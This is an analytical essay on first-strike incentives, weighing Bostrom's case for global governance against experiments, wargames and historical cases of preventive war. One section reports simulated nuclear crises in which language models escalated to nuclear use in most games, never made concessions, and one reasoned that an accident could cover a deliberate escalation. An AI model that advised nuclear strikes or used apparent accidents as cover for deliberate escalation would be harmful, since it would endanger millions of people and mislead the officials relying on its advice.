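An authority strong enough to disarm every state could do great harm. Bostrom calls it a "single point of failure". If people with a terrible ideology captured it, they might never allow anyone to try a better system. Under a world government, people would lose the neighbouring countries that citizens of a badly governed state can now flee to, learn from or ask for help. If that government had kept the only nuclear arsenal, it could make a safe first strike against anyone who rebelled. Even without a tyrant, it might become slow, remote and hard to reform.

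Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority would reduce the chance of devastation over a century from 30 per cent to 5 per cent and bring a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The authority would be worth having only if the tyranny was less than 2.5 times as bad as the devastation. Devastation in Bostrom's sense includes catastrophes from which civilization could recover, and a permanent tyranny could easily be more than 2.5 times as bad as one of those. The comparison would be very different if the devastation meant human extinction.

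Bostrom says the case for stronger governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he leaves others to weigh that case against the dangers. His argument supports only a narrow authority, which would need to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies but wouldn't need to run schools or set taxes. That would make it less oppressive at first. But it might not stay narrow, because a government that wanted much more power could use inspectors who have the right to go anywhere.

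Bostrom's best argument for starting early is that people build better institutions when they aren't terrified. He applies this to surveillance, where a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more brutal one during an emergency. Such a system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and reveal only the information needed for each decision. Nielsen has a similar aim with his "provably beneficial surveillance", which he hopes could protect people without sacrificing liberal values. Bostrom admits that building such a system could help a future tyrant, even if its makers never intended to use it fully.

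Hanson is wary of the early approach because he worries that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and he cites their response to early fears about nanotechnology. He would rather improve governance in general, so that the world could have more of the benefits of governance with fewer of its dangers. Bostrom's practical suggestions are also fairly modest. He recommends using periods of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes, and starting with tighter controls in fields such as biotechnology. These steps seem worth taking even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but they fall far short of creating an authority that could disarm a great power.

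Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could enforce a ban without any treaty. The ability to impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency would be enough to contain the danger from technology, whether or not others thought the superpower's rule legitimate. This would avoid years of bargaining, but he acknowledges that a state with so much power would already amount to a weak form of world government. To gain that power, it would first have to overtake rivals that had good reason to stop it. A state that could already make a safe first strike might use one to disarm them, and the ban would then begin with the kind of attack it was supposed to prevent. Rivals that saw this coming would have the same motive for preventive war that Fearon found in any state about to fall behind.

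## Experiments: what people and language models do when striking first pays

The arguments about bans assume that governments respond to fear, temptation and punishment roughly as the models predict. Nobody can test this with real weapons, so researchers have had volunteers play games with money at stake, asked people to act out nuclear crises, and simulated crises between language models (AI systems that produce text). The results differ. In the simplest games, many people attack a stranger out of fear alone. In a nuclear crisis game with 580 human players, fear gave teams no immediate reason to strike first. The language models used nuclear weapons in almost every game.

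### The red button

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, introduced a game in which two players each have a red button. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the experiment, both players finish with 1,500 points if neither presses. Pressing takes 100 points from the player who presses and 1,000 from the other, and disables the other player's button. Whoever presses first finishes with 1,400 points and the other with 500.

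Attacking never earns anything, so the game leaves out conquest as a motive. A player who cares only about points would press only to avoid losing 1,000 if the other player pressed first. A significant proportion of participants still pressed, and Hey Sigmund reports that most players did when they thought their opponent could attack.

*The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on these experiments, describes staying passive as clearly the best way to maximise earnings, and says that people attack even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack. This seems too harsh on the participants. If the chance of the other player pressing is q, waiting earns 1,500 − 1,000q points on average, while pressing first earns 1,400. Waiting is better only if q is below 10 per cent. If half of all players press, someone who waits can expect only about 1,000 points. A frightened player may therefore be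 right to press, because the others are frightened too. This is the assurance game again, with a trust threshold of 10 per cent instead of 4.

Some players might also press out of spite, since the attack hurts the victim ten times as much as the attacker. Researchers can separate the two motives by disabling one player's button, which leaves the other player with nothing to fear. Any attack that player makes must then have another motive. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 participants and confirmed that people attack in this situation out of fear, not spite.

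In both studies, participants attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders. But these were "minimal groups", which researchers create on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one painter over another. The finding suggests that people don't need a hostile ideology to strike first. It is weak evidence about how two countries that have fought each other before would behave, since their people might have much better reasons to expect an attack.

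### A strike that ends the contest

A player in the button game makes one decision and loses some points. The game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) is closer to the safe first strike. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns far less from then on, and can never retaliate.

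Repetition makes waiting harder. If a rival has a 2 per cent chance of attacking in each round, the chance of an attack at some point in 30 rounds is about 45 per cent. The victim also has more to lose in later rounds, because the savings have grown.

Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, the fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite among players, but a strong fear of it. Correcting this mistaken fear might not make a player safe, because an opponent without spite may still attack out of fear. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

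States are groups, and people may do things for their country that they wouldn't do for themselves. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), in *What Makes People Go to War*, tested this with a conflict between groups. People harmed the other group to protect their own, both by retaliating and by attacking preemptively. When the researchers removed the threat posed by the other group, aggression fell substantially and the result was full peace.

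This is good evidence that the threat caused the attacks, because the researchers controlled whether the threat was present. It also supports Ellsberg's advice to build forces that can't disarm the other side. In Bostrom's scenario, though, removing the threat would mean removing the missiles, and the rival would have to believe they were gone.

### Secret weapons and rising powers

In these games the ability to attack is free. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, made players buy it. Two players earn money over several rounds and can spend some of it on weapons. Whoever has more weapons can pay to strike, which destroys almost all of the victim's ability to earn and leaves the victim unable to strike back.

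A balance of power helped to keep the peace, but the rules give the power to strike to whoever has more weapons, so two players with equal arsenals have little to fear. Equality offers no protection when a first strike is safe, because each of two equal states can disarm the other.

Deterrence was also stronger when players couldn't see how many weapons the other had bought, probably because they couldn't be sure of having more. This result fits Coe and Vaynman's claim that inspections can make an attack easier. It also suggests that a state may benefit when a rival's arsenal stays secret, even if it is trying to find out what the rival has.

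The same three economists ran an experiment on preventive war in *Preventive Wars* (2022). A rising power makes an offer, and a declining power accepts it or fights. The rising power's chance of winning then increases, and the two bargain again. Preventive wars were less frequent when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit to a later offer. Both results support Fearon's account, in which a declining state attacks because nobody can hold the rising one to its promises.

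Communication and repeated dealings also made preventive war less likely. This fits less well with the simplest version of his theory, in which the rising power's promises are worthless. Some players may have kept their promises because they dislike lying, or their rivals may have expected them to do so. A government might feel less bound by a promise, particularly if the leader who made it had since left office.

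### From volunteers to governments

The paid games are useful because researchers can change one condition and keep the rest the same. If people attack when a rival can hurt them but hardly ever when it can't, fear is the likely cause. Historians can rarely isolate a motive this way.

It is much less certain that governments would behave as the volunteers did. A typical participant is a student who may lose the price of a meal. Pressing a button that takes away a stranger's points doesn't kill anyone, so people may be more willing to strike in the games than they would be in a real conflict. Participants also usually lack advisers to calm them, officers who might refuse an order, and a phone line to the other side.

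Other differences point the opposite way. A leader who waits and is wrong loses a country instead of a few euros. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) discusses earlier studies which found that people become greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one. Both conditions apply to governments. It therefore isn't clear whether the games overstate or understate how dangerous states are. The games do show that people sometimes attack even when they aren't cruel and don't stand to gain.

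### When everyone loses together

Bostrom doubts the common hope that a terrible enough danger would force states to cooperate. Economists and biologists have studied a version of this question using climate change games in which everyone loses if too few people contribute.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a student could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a shared account. If the account reached 120 euros, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The researchers set this risk at 90, 50 or 10 per cent and ran ten groups at each level.

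Paying 2 euros every round was a fair share and left a student with 20.

| Risk if the group falls short | Kept after paying a fair share | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated more when the danger was greater. But even at 90 per cent, when everyone paying was worth five times as much as nobody paying, half the groups failed. Each student could hope that somebody else would make up the difference, or decide that the others wouldn't pay and give up.

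In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested which kind of uncertainty undermines cooperation. Players in groups of ten could announce pledges before contributing to prevent a catastrophe. When they knew how much they had to contribute, they usually prevented it, and being unsure how bad it would be made little difference. When they were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed.

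Suppose, for example, that the required total is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 euros, and that failure would cost each of ten players 15 euros. Once the group has contributed 100 euros, each further euro lowers the chance of failure by 1 percentage point. On average, that saves the contributor 15 cents and the whole group 1.50 euros, so each member would rather stop even though the group would gain from continuing. If everyone knew that exactly 150 euros was enough, each of the last few euros would decide whether the catastrophe happened, so contributing them would be well worth it.

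Governments negotiating over first-strike weapons could easily face the worse kind of uncertainty, which is about where the danger begins. They might all agree that a disarming strike would be a disaster but not know whether a state needs 20 hidden warheads to launch one, or 200. A reliable estimate of how far they had to disarm would then do more good than a frightening report about the consequences of war.

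Cooperating is also easier in these games than in a disarmament treaty. A student who contributes while others hold back loses a few extra euros and then faces the same catastrophe as everyone else, whereas a state that disarms while its rival cheats may be destroyed while the rival survives. If people often fail to cooperate in the games, that is some reason to expect states to struggle with treaties. But states can use inspectors, allies and diplomats, which the six anonymous students didn't have, so the students' failure doesn't show that states would fail too.

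### People in nuclear crises

Crisis games, or wargames, are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they make the decision more realistic. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford, told The Record that she generally puts people in groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister. She compares the result to a national security council arguing about what to do.

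*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used such a game with 580 players to study cyberattacks on nuclear forces. A government that thinks hackers might disable its weapons has a motive to use them first, while it still can. The researchers tested this idea against two others. One was that uncertainty about the technology makes governments more careful. The other was that a government that trusts its technology will attack its rival's nuclear forces more aggressively.

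Schneider and colleagues used a quasi-experimental design, comparing different versions of a crisis without the full control of a laboratory experiment. Fear and uncertainty about cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. The researchers worried more about overconfidence. Players who could attack the other side's nuclear systems tended to run more aggressive campaigns against its weapons.

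This seems to contradict the button game, in which fear was enough to make many people strike. One explanation is that groups with assigned roles and a serious scenario think harder than individuals with a button. Another is that striking was safer in the button game. Pressing the red button was certain to disarm the other player and cost very little, whereas a team that feared a cyberattack on its own weapons could not be sure its nuclear strike would succeed, and a failed strike would bring retaliation.

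The second explanation matters more for Bostrom's scenario, where governments would have both the fear and a guarantee of success. Frightened players who hold back when they are unsure of success might strike if they were confident of it. The result is therefore reassuring mainly about a world in which retaliation is likely.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, ran crisis games in early 2023 with people who had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Experienced people may care less about a new technology than theorists do, at least when nobody tells them that it makes a disarming strike possible. There may also have been too few games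 to detect a small effect.

Wargame players may be bolder than real leaders because they know that nobody will die and the game will soon end, or more careful because colleagues are watching. They also respond to a crisis that somebody else wrote, with limited facts and often limited choices. A wargame can reveal arguments and mistakes that theorists overlooked, but it can't show how often a real government would attack.

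### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In some games, a model played against a copy of itself.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

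One of the seven scenarios closely resembled Schelling's reciprocal fear. In the prompt, a model had credible evidence that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and failing to act preemptively meant "certain destruction".

The models' responses varied widely. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn and wrote that the window for preemptive action was closing. Against Gemini, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on bad information could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini then de-escalated, and Claude gradually increased the pressure and won.

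Claude's doubts were justified, because the prompt didn't match the rules. A side that waited was not certain to be destroyed, since the other model had to choose to attack. If the game reached its deadline, the side with more territory won. The scenario therefore tests how a model reacts to being told that striking first gives an advantage, and is not a good test of what a model does when that is true.

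At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and at least one made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation, as a share of the games it played.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
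| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the scoring may explain much of it. The side that acted more aggressively each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Combat wore down forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A model that made a concession gave up territory and got nothing in return. This setup is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to the button game, because aggression brings an advantage even against a peaceful opponent.

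Scoring can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules when games had no deadline. It lost all of those games to the other models, and its median peak escalation level was 175 on Payne's scale, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between threatening to destroy cities and preparing to do it. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game and won 75 per cent of them. On the last turn of one, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

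A state that believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it also faces a deadline, so this result is probably the most relevant to preventive war. But Payne's deadline games also differed in their stories, which included the threat of a first strike and the overthrow of the government. He concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

### Accidents that only went up

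Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident. At a 10 per cent risk, a side that takes ten such actions has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. In the experiment, 86 per cent of games had at least one.

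Including accidents in the simulation is a reasonable way to study how rivals misread each other. One model wrote that its accident might give cover for a deliberate escalation, because the opponent would see both as part of a plan. But accidents also changed the headline result. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and according to Payne's main text, only Gemini chose it. In the other two wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the simulation turned both into attacks on cities. A few of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe these attacks as GPT-5.2's choices.

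*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this result. The post objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict, and that Payne included them when he measured how aggressive the models were. An order that officers refuse or fail to carry out is as much an accident as one they exceed. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or something more severe in at most 11 per cent of its actions. A single tactical strike in a long game was enough to count towards the 95 per cent figure, so news reports that gave only that figure made the bombing sound constant.

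Both numbers are accurate. The 95 per cent matters to someone worried about nuclear war, because one strike in a game is too many, while the share of actions is more informative for comparing the models' general inclinations. The criticism of the accident rule seems right, so if the table is meant to show intentions, its 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 should be zero.

### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, make the more basic objection that wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between language models provide data about language models. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the famous books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer people have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are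 to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts are less likely to end up in training data.

This is plausible, though they acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how training text affects a model's answers. It also weakens Payne's support for the theories. He found that models reasoned about credibility much as Schelling did, but they had probably learned to do so from Schelling and his readers, in which case the similarity isn't new evidence for the theories.

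Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes an earlier wargame in which all five models tested also escalated, in ways that were hard to predict and in some cases to nuclear weapons. Payne cites a comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models playing out a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Both groups faced the same crisis, so the comparison is more informative than a simulation without people. The difference between them is a good reason not to use a model's choices to predict what a government would do.

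The models also differ too much from each other to represent a single kind of rational leader. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2, set in a different crisis, lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern with confidence, and that newer versions of the models might behave differently.

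Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to write scenarios, question human players and analyse transcripts. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let the models make nuclear decisions, but he expects armed forces to use them increasingly for advice in a crisis. If they do, the effect of deadlines should be tested further. A model that seems cautious in an open-ended crisis might recommend a nuclear strike when told that time is running out, and a government that feared a rival could safely strike first would nearly always think time was running out.

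## The historical record: states that could have struck first

The volunteers and language models in these experiments had little or nothing to lose, whereas governments could lose their countries. Historians can study how often governments attacked because they feared an attack, and what they did when they seemed able to destroy a rival's weapons.

### How often states attack out of fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if the attacker acted mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. According to a Carnegie Council essay, he found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six Day War of 1967. The essay attributes the small number to uncertainty. When a hostile neighbour mobilizes, a government can rarely tell whether the neighbour is planning an attack or preparing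 to resist one.

The Six Day War is the closest of the three to a safe first strike. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, and Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours. RAND's *Striking First* describes Israel's decision to attack as relatively easy, because striking first looked highly advantageous and the threat looked certain. It adds that such situations are extremely rare. Preemptive wars may therefore be rare because governments seldom have such strong reasons to attack, rather than because they hold back when they do.

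Reiter's count of preemptive wars can leave out wars that a first-strike advantage helped cause. Japan's need for secrecy before it attacked Russia in 1904 may have prevented a settlement, but the war would count as preemptive only if Japan expected Russia to attack soon.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reached a much higher figure. He studied the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that caused more than 1,000 battle casualties. Existing databases classify the states in each war as revisionist, meaning they wanted to change the existing order, or as status quo powers. Lindley reasoned that a status quo power that attacks a revisionist one is almost certainly trying to forestall a threat. Depending on the exact rule, 19 to 33 per cent of the wars were preemptive or preventive. His best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars.

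Preventive wars probably account for most of the difference between Reiter's count of three and Lindley's 23. Reiter excluded them, while Lindley couldn't separate them from preemptive wars because the databases don't record how imminent the attacker thought the threat was. Lindley's rule also infers a government's motive from whether it is labeled status quo or revisionist. But a status quo power might attack for reasons other than fear, and a revisionist power might attack out of fear, as Germany arguably did in 1914.

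The preemptive and preventive attackers Lindley studied had less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of their victims. Most of the preemptive and preventive wars were therefore desperate gambles, very unlike a safe first strike. In earlier work, Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut found that states won 73 per cent of the wars they started in the 1800s but only 33 per cent after 1945. Governments often seem to overestimate what an attack will achieve, so one might launch a first strike that it wrongly believed was safe.

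Both counts start from wars that happened, but a proper test of the theory would also include the times when a state had a large first-strike advantage and held back. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), which covers Europe over a longer period, calls the evidence that advantages for the attacker cause war "decidedly mixed". As the theory would predict, neighbours have fought each other much more often than distant states have, and the great powers have kept the peace since nuclear weapons arrived. Little else in the European record clearly supports the theory.

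### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. In Fearon's bargaining model, a state has the strongest reason for preventive war under these conditions.

According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread among Americans and influenced postwar planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because the country prided itself on never striking first. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured a war for peace, and the government quickly disowned his remarks.

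The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly common in the United States until late 1954. The title refers to the American advantage, which would disappear whether or not the country used it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that they might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

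*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, claims that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing. Eisenhower's letter suggests that this claim is too strong, although no president adopted preventive war.

The monopoly was also less useful than it sounds. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, concluded that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia after such an attack. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

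America would have been fairly safe in such a war, but its allies in Europe would not. Bombing cities would also not have disarmed the Soviet Union, since most of its army would have survived. *Striking First* gives this period as an example of how readily leaders turn to deterrence when a threat is uncertain and an attack looks only slightly better than the alternatives.

### The Berlin crisis of 1961

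By 1961 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and a nuclear force far superior to the Soviet Union's. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to let East Germany control access to West Berlin (The American Prospect, 1994). If fighting broke out there, the Western armies would probably lose, and President Kennedy would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The US military had one main plan for nuclear war, SIOP-62. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the plan would have killed an estimated 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, or about 7 per cent of everyone then alive. China had no part in the dispute over Berlin.

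Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's national security staff, objected in a memorandum of 5 September 1961, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, that SIOP-62 was essentially a plan for responding to a Soviet attack, and that the size of the response depended on how much warning the United States received. He thought the United States might want to attack first in a crisis over Berlin. According to a summary written two days later, an annex to the memorandum described a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach America.

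A small attack seemed possible because the Soviet Union had few such forces. American intelligence estimated that month that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Kaysen's annex put the likely Soviet death toll at about half a million to a million, less than a hundredth of the toll expected from SIOP-62.

Even a very good attack would probably have missed something. For SIOP-62, planners seem to have wanted as much as a 97 per cent assurance of destroying each of the first 200 targets. At that rate, an average of six targets would have survived, and if each success or failure was independent, the chance of destroying all 200 would have been about 0.2 per cent. Kaysen's list was shorter, which improved the odds, but one surviving bomber or missile could have destroyed an American city. A strike limited to intercontinental forces would also have spared many of the shorter-range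 missiles and bombers that threatened Western Europe.

Kennedy knew about the proposal, but documents published by the National Security Archive indicate that he was even more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. Kaysen meant the attack for a war over Berlin, which never came. East Germany had built the Berlin Wall in August, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October. Nobody knows what Kennedy would have done if Soviet troops had been defeating American troops.

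### Why the United States held back

*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly. Other explanations are the shortage of bombs, doubt about whether an attack would work, and fear for US allies. These explanations don't apply equally to both cases, or to a world in which a first strike really is safe.

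| Reason for restraint | 1945–1949 | 1961 | With a truly safe first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few weapons | Strong | Weak | Gone |
| Doubt about destroying every enemy weapon | No Soviet weapons yet | Strong | Gone |
| Soviet revenge on Western Europe | Strong | Strong | Gone only if allies are safe too |
| Moral aversion | Present | Present | Still present |

It is hard to know how much moral aversion mattered, because there were also practical reasons not to strike. Officials who thought a surprise attack was wrong also had studies predicting that it would fail or kill millions of people in Europe. A president's refusal to use a reliable plan would be much better evidence that moral aversion mattered.

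A person can consistently accept terrible retaliation and refuse to start a war, so morality may have restrained even a government that had bombed Hiroshima and was prepared to kill 200 million people. If such scruples were the main reason for its restraint, this history is encouraging, since they could also prevent a safe first strike. But if the main reason was practical obstacles, we can learn little from this history about what governments would do once a new technology had removed them.

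### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have been more willing to attack a rival that is still trying to build its first bomb. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Unlike the counts of wars, its data include attacks that states considered but did not carry out.

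They found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries also made an attack significantly more likely. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same figure for violent conflict. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the result on new cases.

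This supports the view that the relationship between two states matters as much as the technology. The threat of retaliation can also matter. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that such attacks are relatively rare, though Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* finds an upward trend between 1942 and 2023.

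Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the most famous case. An article on the History News Network calls the strike "undoubtedly wise". The reactor never produced plutonium for a bomb, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

But Iraq moved to enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors learned the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Striking First* notes that Iraq was very successful at making its programme less vulnerable after the raid. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, concludes that preventive attacks have generally failed to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

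Judging the raid requires guessing what Iraq would have done without it. If Saddam Hussein was already determined to build a bomb, the raid destroyed useful equipment and probably gained time. If he was undecided, it may have led him to spend much more on a programme that was harder to find. A strike can delay a government's weapons programme and also make the government want the weapon more.

### Iran since June 2025

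Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. It calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent considered weapons-grade. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs but didn't mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*.

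Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined in. President Trump said the 12 days of strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed to let inspectors back into undamaged facilities, but it halted that arrangement after European governments secured the return of UN sanctions. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that Iran declared the 2015 nuclear agreement over in October.

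A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again. The most intense fighting wound down in April. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still could not verify where the 440.9 kg was or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency had also lost track of more than eight tonnes of less enriched uranium. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026) adds that the agency did not know how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had left.

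The IAEA does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*).

The strikes damaged Iran's facilities and may have set it back years. But Grossi said in June 2026 that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. If so, Iran still has uranium on which it has done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months after the first strikes, which suggests they didn't think those strikes had settled the matter.

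Iran still denies wanting a bomb. Whether the strikes have made an Iranian bomb more or less likely depends partly on work that inspectors can no longer see. The inspectors also face the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described in Iraq. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. When the United States offered 20 million dollars for information about the programme, Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy.

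### Near misses and luck

The nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, but they may have come close. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Reflected sunlight had triggered the alarm.

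Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered three ways a nuclear war might have started: directly from a crisis, through an accident or false alarm, or out of a conventional war. He put the expected probability of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year. The engineer Hellman points out that at this rate, a child born today would be more likely than not to see deterrence fail.

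Such estimates depend heavily on how close each near miss came to war. If there were ten, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of at least one war was about 65 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was just under 10 per cent. The people involved also disagreed about the risk. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at one in three or more, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100, according to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*.

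Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller both argued that nuclear war was always unlikely, but for different reasons. Waltz thought that even reckless leaders become careful when a war could destroy their country. Mueller thinks the great powers had little desire for another world war after 1945, and that nuclear weapons made little difference. He has also called the consequences of the weapons' spread to other countries "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible".

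A safe first strike would undermine Waltz's explanation, because leaders would no longer expect the attacker's country to be destroyed. Mueller's explanation could still hold, since a government that doesn't want a war may not start one merely because it could win. But it might attack if it feared that its rival wanted one.

### What survival can prove

Forecasters often start with how frequently an event has happened before, but Scoblic and Mandel (2022) observe that there is no such record for nuclear war. Brookings goes further, arguing that past frequency is no guide to the risk of nuclear war and that nobody can judge between people's subjective estimates. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because decades without a nuclear war are evidence against the highest estimates.

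Suppose someone in 1949 thought the annual risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent. By 2026, 77 years without nuclear war should have changed those probabilities as follows.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 66% |
| 1% | 46% | 33% |
| 5% | 2% | 1% |

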